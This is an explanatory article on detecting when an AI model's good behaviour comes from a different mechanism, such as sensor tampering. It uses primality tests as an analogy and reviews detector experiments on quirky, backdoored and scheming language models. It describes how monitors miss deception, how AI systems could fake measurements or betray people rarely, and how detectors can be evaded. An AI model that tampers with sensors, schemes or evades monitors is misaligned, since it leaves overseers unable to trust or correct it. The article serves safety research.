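Modulo 561, $2^{140}$ is 67 and its square, $2^{280}$, is 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 (67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1). If $n$ is prime, the only square roots of 1 modulo $n$ are 1 and −1, because $y^2 - 1$ equals $(y-1)(y+1)$ and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Since 67 is neither 1 nor −1 modulo 561, 561 can't be prime. Its prime factors are 3, 11 and 17. When $y$ is 67, $y-1$ is 66, which is divisible by 3 and 11, and $y+1$ is 68, which is divisible by 17. At least three quarters of all bases expose any given odd composite number, so ten random bases would all fail to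 expose it less than once in a million tries.

A second good test, a randomized version of the AKS test, replaces the number $a$ with an expression that contains an unknown $X$. If you multiply out $(X+1)^5$, you get

$$X^5 + 5X^4 + 10X^3 + 10X^2 + 5X + 1,$$

and 5 divides every coefficient between the first and the last. This happens for every prime and for no composite number. With 561, for instance, the coefficient of $X^3$ isn't a multiple of 561. But if you substitute any whole number for $X$, the middle terms add up to a multiple of 561, and this cancellation is what fools the Fermat test. Multiplying out the whole expression would take far too long for a large $n$, so the test sets $X^r$ equal to 1 for some small $r$, which leaves only $r$ terms to track.

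Both tests resemble the Fermat test, but Christiano pointed out that there is no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into either of them automatically. People had the Fermat test for centuries before they had a good primality test, and a training process could find something like the Fermat test and stop there. A general method that turned the Fermat test into a correct test, without being given any facts about numbers, would have to rediscover something about primes that mathematicians didn't know until the 1970s, which Christiano thought would be difficult.

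*All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies* separates two requirements for a detector. First, there must be an efficient algorithm that takes an input and identifies which mechanism the model used on it. Second, there must be an efficient algorithm that takes the model and produces the first algorithm. For prime numbers, the Miller–Rabin test meets the first requirement, but we have no method that would have produced it from the Fermat test. Anomaly detection needs both because nobody will give developers a finished tampering test for a new model.

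Christiano agreed with most of this but thought the second requirement was too strong as stated. Suppose a program outputs 1 if A or B is true, and someone has scrambled it so that nobody without the key can identify A and B. Anyone with the key could unscramble the program and check which one was true, so a discriminator exists, but finding it from the scrambled program alone could be infeasible. Christiano wasn't troubled by this example because producing the scrambled program requires the key. If training can find the program, it should be able to find the key too.

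Christiano therefore wanted a weaker version, in which the method also gets advice that is no harder to learn than the model. For primes, the advice might be to take the Fermat test and randomize certain parts of it, and it would have to be shorter than a description of the test. He thought somebody might find such advice, particularly for the AKS test, which replaces one part of the calculation. Even then, the Fermat test might be easier to learn in training than the advice.

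Randomizing a part works immediately in another of his examples. The determinant of a two-by-two grid of numbers, with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, is $ad - bc$. It is 0 if the top row is all zeros, whatever the other two numbers are. It is also 0 for the grid with 1 and 2 above 3 and 6, because 1 × 6 happens to equal 2 × 3. Keeping the zeros and replacing the other numbers with random ones distinguishes the two cases, because the first determinant will still be 0 and the second almost certainly won't. The same method works on huge grids. In the Fermat test, the obvious part to randomize is $a$, but that doesn't help with 561, which passes for every $a$.

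ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes an easier situation, in which scientists use gliders to explain a pattern in the Game of Life and want to tell which occurrences of the pattern a glider caused. A glider is a definite arrangement of cells, so they can look for one in each case. There is nothing similar to look for in the Fermat test, because the calculation never contains the factors of $n$, even though its result depends on them.

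### The conjecture and its odds

ARC's "plan A" in 2022 relied on the conjecture that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be efficiently distinguished. A counterexample would be a function that can output 1 for two clearly different reasons, with no known efficient way to tell which reason applied for a given input. Christiano didn't know of any. He thought there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

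He had some reason to be hopeful. It would be odd for a hidden structure to affect what a program does without leaving any detectable trace, and primality, which looked like the best candidate for a counterexample, turned out to have good tests. But a claim about every possible program would have consequences for number theory, physical systems and neural networks, and most claims that sweeping are false. He also didn't think the lack of counterexamples was strong evidence, because as long as nobody can define "distinct mechanisms", people can redraw the categories to avoid an awkward example.

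Cryptography offers a stronger candidate than primality. Take $N$ = 21 = 3 × 7. A number's Jacobi symbol is the product of two signs, one for each prime. Each sign is 1 if the number leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by that prime, and −1 if it doesn't. For 4, which is a square, both signs are 1, so the symbol is 1. For 5, both signs are −1, so their product is also 1. A fast method computes the symbol without the factors of $N$. But when $N$ is the product of two very large primes, cryptographers assume that nobody without the factors can efficiently tell numbers like 4 from numbers like 5 noticeably better than by guessing.

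If the clean set contained only squares, the normal reason for a symbol of 1 would be that the number is a square, and a number like 5 would go undetected. Labeled examples wouldn't help either. If both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, as 3 and 7 do, anyone can produce examples of both kinds by squaring random numbers and negating some of the results. So if a program could efficiently learn the difference from labels, the cryptographers' assumption would be false.

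Whether this refutes the conjecture depends on two questions. The first is whether $N$ is a fixed part of the model. If it is, its factors are a short piece of advice that solves the problem, although finding them may be infeasible. This defense of the conjecture isn't available if each input has a new $N$. The second question is whether the two cases are different mechanisms. The fast method never handles the two signs separately, so a defender of the conjecture could say that it has one mechanism, which treats 4 and 5 alike.

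Christiano considered the same defense for primes, and one explanation does cover both kinds of number. A number $n$ passes for every $a$ exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for each prime factor $p$. A prime meets this condition because its only prime factor is $n$ itself. But a detector that treated this explanation as the normal reason for passing would accept the Carmichael number 561, so the defense would not help someone who wanted a prime. To make the defense useful, one would also have to show that real and faked safety, unlike primes and Carmichael numbers, are separate mechanisms.

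Four years later there is still no conjecture precise enough for a counterexample to refute. Winer notes in his Alignment Research Center (ARC) post that most cryptographers believe an algorithm can be scrambled to hide everything about it except its inputs and outputs, which is one reason ARC wants to watch training. Watching training might help with hidden keys, but it isn't clear that it would help with the Fermat test, because a model that learned only that test would never have learned to tell primes from composites that pass it.

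### If no test exists

If no discriminator exists, other methods would fail along with anomaly detection. Models are usually taught to report tampering by showing them examples with correct labels. But ARC pointed out that even perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated situations would not help if no efficient program can compute the answer, because training can only find programs that exist. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, would fail for the same reason. It can help people find a discriminator when they have no way to train one, but only if one exists.

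Christiano also considered debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and amplification, in which people use AI help to break hard questions into easier ones. Both would work only if planning didn't require an opaque predictor. If the best plans came from such a predictor, a debater would be no better able than anyone else to tell safety from tampering. Developers might still get a safe system that was weaker than its competitors, but Christiano considered that dangerous too if other developers didn't hold back.

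He conceded that such a model might not "know" it was deceiving anyone, and that some people might not want to call the result an alignment failure. He thought the label mattered little if the AI still took creative and competent actions that disempowered humanity. This possible lack of knowledge is also the biggest difference from a deceptive policy. The day-50 model computes whether the date is below 50, and that value separates its honest days from its attack, but a predictor like the Fermat test may contain no such value.

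Benton suspected that the general conjecture is false. But he reasoned that nobody could align such an AI if there were no way to tell good outcomes from tampering. He therefore preferred to assume that a test for tampering exists, and to look for what makes tampering different from the general case. Christiano wanted to settle the general conjecture first. He thought that if it was false, researchers ought to be able to find a counterexample, and if it was true, the reason might show how to build the test.

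### Sensors that are hard to fool

If mechanisms can't always be told apart, people could try to make tampering harder than doing the job. They would install many redundant sensors, study how each could fail, and have people and AI systems try to fool the sensors. Christiano thought it "kind of insane" to imagine a rebellion in the modern world that succeeded and left no trace. People could reject any recorded actions and observations that might be the result of tampering, without having to prove that a rebellion was under way.

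*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) explains why redundancy helps. In the ordinary causal systems it covers, a "mechanistic" anomaly is a change in the process being measured, not a change inside an AI. Such a change can spread to everything that depends on the process, while a faulty reading affects only the reading. If a boiler breaks down, the radiators get cold, but if only its thermometer breaks, they stay warm. Sensors that measure the consequences of a theft can therefore expose a fake picture of the diamond, unless someone fakes those readings too.

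One commenter proposed hiding a tag with a cryptographic secret inside the diamond. The tag would draw power from the light in the room and keep proving its identity to a high-speed camera. A thief with a replica would have to extract the secret or reroute the signal between two frames. The commenter wasn't sure the idea would extend beyond diamonds in vaults. For example, people don't carry a secret that would stop working if they died or were harmed.

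Christiano had two worries about relying on sensors. First, a predictor might take a sensor reading to be whatever ends up stored in some data center. A successful rebellion could then rewrite the records, and no camera design would prevent that. Second, the most capable AI systems might all be willing to tamper, with only the balance of physical power stopping them. He thought this situation would be unstable, since one mistaken assumption or outside shock could tip the balance.

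### Tampering that takes effort

A less demanding goal is to make sensors so robust that nobody fools them by accident. A planner that tries random actions would then almost never tamper with them, so any plan that did would almost certainly come from something aiming to tamper. The distinction between tampering and doing the job might then be found in whatever proposes the plan, even if it isn't in the predictor.

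Carmichael numbers show how this could work. Random search rarely finds one, and they get rarer relative to primes as numbers grow. Below a billion there are 646 of them and more than 50 million primes, or about one for every 79,000 primes. But someone can build one deliberately by finding a $k$ for which $6k+1$, $12k+1$ and $18k+1$ are all prime and multiplying the three together. With $k = 1$ this gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729. Anyone who makes a false prime this way knows its factors, so a detector that could follow the construction would recognize the result immediately.

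This hope doesn't cover a proposer that searches through candidates until one passes the Fermat test and has the other requested property. Such a proposer doesn't know the candidates' factors and isn't trying to find an impostor. This is why Christiano thought the second step was the main obstacle. If a predictor can forecast success without distinguishing the mechanisms, a proposer may be able to find successful plans without distinguishing them either. He didn't think this followed automatically, and he couldn't easily adapt the primality example to show it happening.

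His last fallback was to show that the systems people worry about do understand what they are doing. A number's being prime has little internal structure to understand, whereas a theft has many parts. If researchers could define the kind of understanding that rules out cases like the Fermat test, they could check whether a given model has it. They could also ask the model many questions about what is happening in the world and monitor whether it becomes harder for the model to answer honestly.

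## What detectors have shown on real networks

Nobody has tried ARC's proposed detector on a real network, because nobody can yet produce the explanation it needs. Researchers have instead built simpler detectors that measure how unusual a model's internal activity is compared with its activity on trusted examples, without testing any explanation of why the model behaves well. When one of these detectors catches a model switching mechanisms, we learn that the switch left a trace inside the model, which ARC's argument requires, but not that an explanation of the good behavior would have failed to cover the new case. When a detector misses a switch, the measure may just have been too crude.

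### Distance from trusted activity

When a network processes an input, each of its units outputs a number, called its activation. A common detector compares the activations in one layer with those from a clean set:

1. Run the model on the trusted examples and record the activations each time.
2. Compute the average of each activation, which gives a list $\mu$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.
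3. For a new input with activations $x$, compute the Mahalanobis distance
$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$
4. Raise an alarm if the distance is above some threshold, for instance one that only 1% of trusted examples exceed.

The formula measures each difference relative to normal variation. Suppose two units nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the distance is about 1.5. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, the distance is about 6.7, although neither value is unusual by itself.

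This rule would probably react to a harmless new year as readily as to the day-50 model's date check.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the signal of a planted backdoor appears in different layers in different models: the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2. The paper's detector therefore scores every layer and combines the results. The paper also reports that the clearest signs of misbehavior were in directions that barely vary on clean inputs. Xu relies on the same pattern in hoping to flag quantities that were essentially constant in training.

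### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test in which one model has two ways of answering. They trained language models to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In Bob's version of addition, the first digit of every sum is one too high, so 12 + 14 is 36. When the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the model answering as Bob only checks for negation words such as "never". They trained eight of these quirky models on each of 12 sets of questions, 96 in total.

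Mallen and colleagues trained the detector only on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each set. They first trained a probe on each layer to predict the model's answer, then applied the Mahalanobis rule to the list of probe outputs. They tested the detector on the hardest quarter, where it had to distinguish Bob's questions from Alice's.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous example a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The detector's average AUROC was 0.95 with the best kinds of probe and 0.90 with the worst. AUROC was close to 1 on nearly all the sets where the model had learned to behave very differently for the two names, and lower on the others.

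A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still be of limited use in practice. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous examples follow bell curves of equal width. The detector then catches half of the anomalous examples if it flags 1% of the normal ones. If people could tolerate only one false alarm per million normal examples, it would catch fewer than one anomaly in 100. Over a billion uses of Xu's model, which betrays people one time in a billion, flagging 1% of normal examples would raise about ten million false alarms and give a 50% chance of catching the one betrayal.

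Choosing a threshold is a separate difficulty. Suppose Alice's easy questions score around 2, her hard questions around 10 and Bob's hard questions around 14. The AUROC is perfect because Bob's hard questions always score above Alice's. But a developer who has only the easy questions would set the threshold at 3 or 4 and flag every hard question, including the ones the model answered honestly. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be hard here. Their test includes a harmless shift from easy questions to hard ones, but they report no false alarm rate for it.

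The models were deliberately trained to give the wrong answers, and the 0.95 figure covers both the questions on which Alice and Bob agree and those on which they disagree. The correct answers still seem to be present inside the models. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions could recover much of the truth from the model's activations on Bob's hard ones, with the best method recovering about 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts.

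### Sixteen names each

A detector could have passed this test trivially, because every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and any sign of a different name was enough to identify Bob. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group where the work began, made the test harder by using many Alice-like and Bob-like names. In a progress report on one model, Mistral 7B, the best detector that learned only from trusted examples applied the Mahalanobis rule directly to activations and reached an average AUROC of 0.87. Another detector reached 0.94, but it also had access to the unlabeled test examples.

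The progress report also gives evidence that the threshold problem is real. On questions about whether a city has more than a certain number of people, the activations for Alice's hard questions were clearly separate from those for her easy ones. This harmless increase in difficulty shifted the activations in a different direction from the shift between Alice and Bob.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, describe the full experiment on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. There were 16 names of each kind. The trusted set used four Alice-like names and only easy questions, while the test used twelve other names of each kind and only hard questions. They tried many combinations of internal measurements and scoring rules and found none that worked across all models and tasks. These are the AUROCs of detectors that learned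 from trusted examples alone:

| Questions | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
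| Sentiment of a review | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name on the hemisphere, implication and science questions, so there was little to detect, which explains some of the detectors' low scores. But it had learned to do so on city populations and sentiment, and the average detector did no better than guessing there either.

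The detectors had the reverse problem with Mistral on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The model had barely learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, yet the detectors averaged 0.88. Perhaps the model worked out the answer the same way for both groups, and the detectors were recognizing only which group a name belonged to, which the model had learned in training.

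The science questions contained an accidental shift. More than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set, and more than 99% were "false" in the hard test set. This extreme but harmless change may be why the detectors did so badly there.

Johnston and colleagues also looked separately at the questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer, as they do when a sum is wrong by either rule. With the Mahalanobis rule on Mistral's activations, the AUROC was 0.83 when the answers agreed and 0.79 when they differed. The detector therefore wasn't relying on unusual answers, though some of its success may still come from the names.

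Another group of detectors comes slightly closer to ARC's idea. They use attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if one component's activity were replaced with its average. These estimates indicate which components the answer depends on, while raw activations only indicate what was active. On the implication questions, a detector that compares each input with its nearest trusted neighbors had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance, when it used Mistral's activations, and 0.96 when it used the attribution estimates. Across all question sets, though, the two approaches did about equally well on Mistral, and combining them didn't help.

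Most of the other detectors gave similar results. Across question sets and layers, the Mahalanobis rule correlated at 0.97 with the nearest-neighbor rule and at 0.99 with a count of features never active on trusted examples. Its correlation with an attribution-based detector was 0.60. Trying a dozen rules on the same activations therefore gives little more information than trying one.

A probe meant to distinguish misconceptions from true statements averaged only 0.64 on Mistral. Johnston and colleagues had adapted it from a method that Anthropic used with much more success on "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted hostile behavior. They point out that their models follow faulty rules and have no intention to deceive. They think detectors like theirs may be useful where the stakes are low, but high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

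### Passing every test

The quirky models came shortly after a Redwood Research benchmark (2023) that includes the vault programs and the stories about AIs with profit targets. Roger and colleagues designed the benchmark so that real and faked successes give matching outputs, with every measurement looking good in both. They wrote the deception into the data themselves, using hand-written program templates and stories by GPT-4, and the model under study only had to predict the measurements.

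Many of the untrusted examples also differ from the trusted ones without involving tampering. Some vault programs protect the diamond with actions that never appear in the trusted set. In some stories the AI really does make the money, but by hacking or forgery, so its plan sounds like tampering even though the auditors' findings are true.

One of the detectors in the benchmark is close to ordinary anomaly detection. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish trusted examples with good measurements from untrusted ones with good measurements, hoping that faked measurements would differ more from the trusted examples than real ones did. The probe beat the simple baselines on the vault programs and the stories. On the stories, it fell far short of a probe trained on the true answers, which was nearly perfect, so the model's activity contained information that the detectors missed. Training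 on the trusted stories alone could make detection worse, because some models then ranked faked profits above real ones.

The benchmark also has a set about computer code, and every detector did badly on it. The model reads a programming problem, some test cases and a proposed solution. One example of a fake success is a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first, which passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The trusted set contains only functions of up to four lines. Simple baselines did better than the specialized detectors, but no method came close to a probe trained on the true answers.

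Roger and colleagues consider the code set the only one close to a problem that developers will soon face. They consider the vault programs, where several detectors did well, the least realistic. The comparison isn't quite fair to the detectors, since the model had trouble predicting whether a function would pass its tests and so may often have lacked the information that a function was wrong.

All of these results are AUROCs for distinguishing real successes from faked ones. The benchmark covers harmless shift in this sense, but Roger and colleagues did not measure how many honest cases exceeded a threshold set on trusted examples.

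### Planted triggers

Most recent experiments use backdoors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tests a method that makes small changes to the weights and checks whether the model's errors on a new input rise and fall with its errors on trusted examples.

In their image tests, a hidden pattern makes a classifier label a picture as, say, an airplane, so the output matches the one for a real airplane. They scored each defense on a scale where 0.5 means that it achieved nothing and 1 means that it stopped every triggered image without affecting the others. Over 25 combinations of trigger type and image collection, their best detector that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best existing defense averaged 0.83. They chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest score, so these are best-case results, not what an owner could expect from a threshold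 set in advance.

They also trained small language models to reply with a hostile phrase when a certain condition held. When the condition was a fixed tag in the prompt and the model had learned it well, the Mahalanobis rule reached an AUROC of 0.94. When the condition was that the user was a software engineer, which the model had to infer from a biography, the rule's AUROC fell to 0.55, close to guessing. Functional attribution stayed at 0.98 or above in both cases.

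In these language tests, the normal and anomalous outputs differed. Searching the replies for the hostile phrase would have found every anomalous case, and because the score depends on the model's own reply, an unusual reply may be enough to lower it. In a further test on a quirky addition model, both kinds of output were just "True" or "False", and the method separated Bob's examples from Alice's perfectly. That test used only the two original names, and its questions were no harder than the trusted ones.

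The researchers tested the method on unfamiliar images, though they counted a strong reaction as a success. Photographs of house numbers, shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, formed clusters far from all the other images. On a standard benchmark for a similar classifier, a version of the method gave unfamiliar images a more anomalous score than familiar ones in 86 to 90% of comparisons. For someone who wants to catch only betrayals, these would be false alarms, because nobody had planted a trigger in the unfamiliar images.

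Another of their experiments bears on Matolcsi's worry about small betrayals in the clean set. They replaced 5% of the trusted images with images containing the trigger the detector was supposed to catch. The AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the simplest version of the detector, and from 1.00 to 0.88 for a version that compares images within each category. Using images with a different trigger made almost no difference. This fits the view that contamination mainly protects an attack that uses the same mechanism as the contaminating images, at least when the mechanisms are as separate as two image triggers.

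The method took 12 seconds per example on a language model with about two billion weights, compared with about a tenth of a second for detectors that only read activations. It took 26 seconds on a model with eight billion weights. That could be too slow to stop an AI that acts directly, although in image tests, using about 85% fewer altered copies caused little loss.

Detectors based on activations are also weak against models or inputs that someone has optimized to evade them.

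### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The clearest measurement of false alarms comes from Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They studied guard models, which read a conversation between a user and an AI assistant and judge whether it is safe. Existing guard models were trained on examples of most known failures, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on data that excluded seven kinds of failure.

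They then added detectors for unfamiliar conversations. One used the Mahalanobis rule, and the other used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case one trained on safe conversations. They set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of safe conversations of a familiar kind. As a test of harmless novelty, they also translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The table gives the share of conversations that each monitor flagged:

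| Conversations | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that get past safety training | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| Pretending that a failed tool call worked | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Secretly using tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
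| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| Average of these seven | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% |

Adding the Mahalanobis rule improved the detection of failures by six percentage points on average, but it also flagged nearly every harmless conversation in a language the monitor hadn't been trained on. This is the false alarm problem that Christiano and Matolcsi described, though here people can easily see that the conversations are harmless. The perplexity detector provided most of the improvement with far fewer false alarms.

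Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's set of normal examples. The false alarm rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and the average detection rate stayed at 44.8%. So Xu's idea of reviewing alarms and whitelisting the harmless ones can work quickly when one kind of novelty causes most of the alarms. Still, 7.6% is several times the 1% the threshold was supposed to allow. The seven failure sets don't test whether the updated detector would catch a harmful conversation in Swahili.

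The improvement on deceptive conversations is modest. Even the monitor with the Mahalanobis rule missed more than 97% of the cases where an assistant pretended that a tool had worked, and more than half of the scheming cases. In all of these tests the failure is in the text itself, so the outputs did not match. In the scheming conversations, for instance, the assistant's written reasoning shows that it suspects a test and is planning harm for later. Feng and colleagues assembled or generated the failures on purpose, so none arose while the monitor was running on a real assistant.

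Their Mahalanobis detector also measures the guard model's activations as it reads the conversation, not those of the assistant that wrote the replies. It can flag an unusual conversation, but it has no access to the mechanism that produced the replies, so an ordinary reply written for a hostile reason would appear normal.

### Tests closer to a real betrayal

In all the main experiments so far, researchers either trained the unusual behavior into a model or wrote the examples themselves. Erik Jenner, who has worked on practical detectors, considers this a weakness of backdoors as a stand-in for scheming. A backdoored model has practiced its bad behavior many times in training, whereas a scheming model would be misbehaving for the first time. Retraining on trusted data is a decent defense against backdoors, but it makes no sense against a scheming model, which has already behaved well on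 that data.

Jenner suggested that adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly altered to make a model give a wrong answer, might be a better stand-in because the model hasn't been trained to handle them. Researchers have run small experiments of this kind on images, though these did not involve anything like a plan. EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of about 0.8 on altered images shown to an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such alterations. Functional attribution scored between 0.88 and 0.98 on four kinds of altered image, but only in a version that compares the test images with each other as well as with trusted ones.

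He also proposed testing detectors on different mechanisms that ordinary language models already have, such as the two reasons for writing "12:04" in Christiano's example. The difference between the mechanisms would have arisen on its own, and the outputs would be identical. None of the experiments above does this with a language model.

Jenner also proposes training models against a detector to see whether they learn to avoid it, and varying how far the test cases differ from the trusted ones. His main worry is that any benchmark where researchers know the right answer may be a poor guide to realistic cases, and that this may be hard to check. He hopes to reduce this risk with many benchmarks that each isolate one difficulty, and with detectors that do well on all of them. The detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried do not do well on every question set, even within a single family.

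A commenter on Jenner's proposals suggested finding a string that makes a model answer "170" to any arithmetic problem, then asking the model for 78 + 92 with and without the string. The model should answer 170 both times, and it should get there by adding only when the string is absent. Jenner agreed that the string ought to count as an unusual mechanism, but pointed out that when it leads to the correct answer, it is hard to know how much the model is using that mechanism. The model might still be adding, in which case a detector would be right to raise no alarm.
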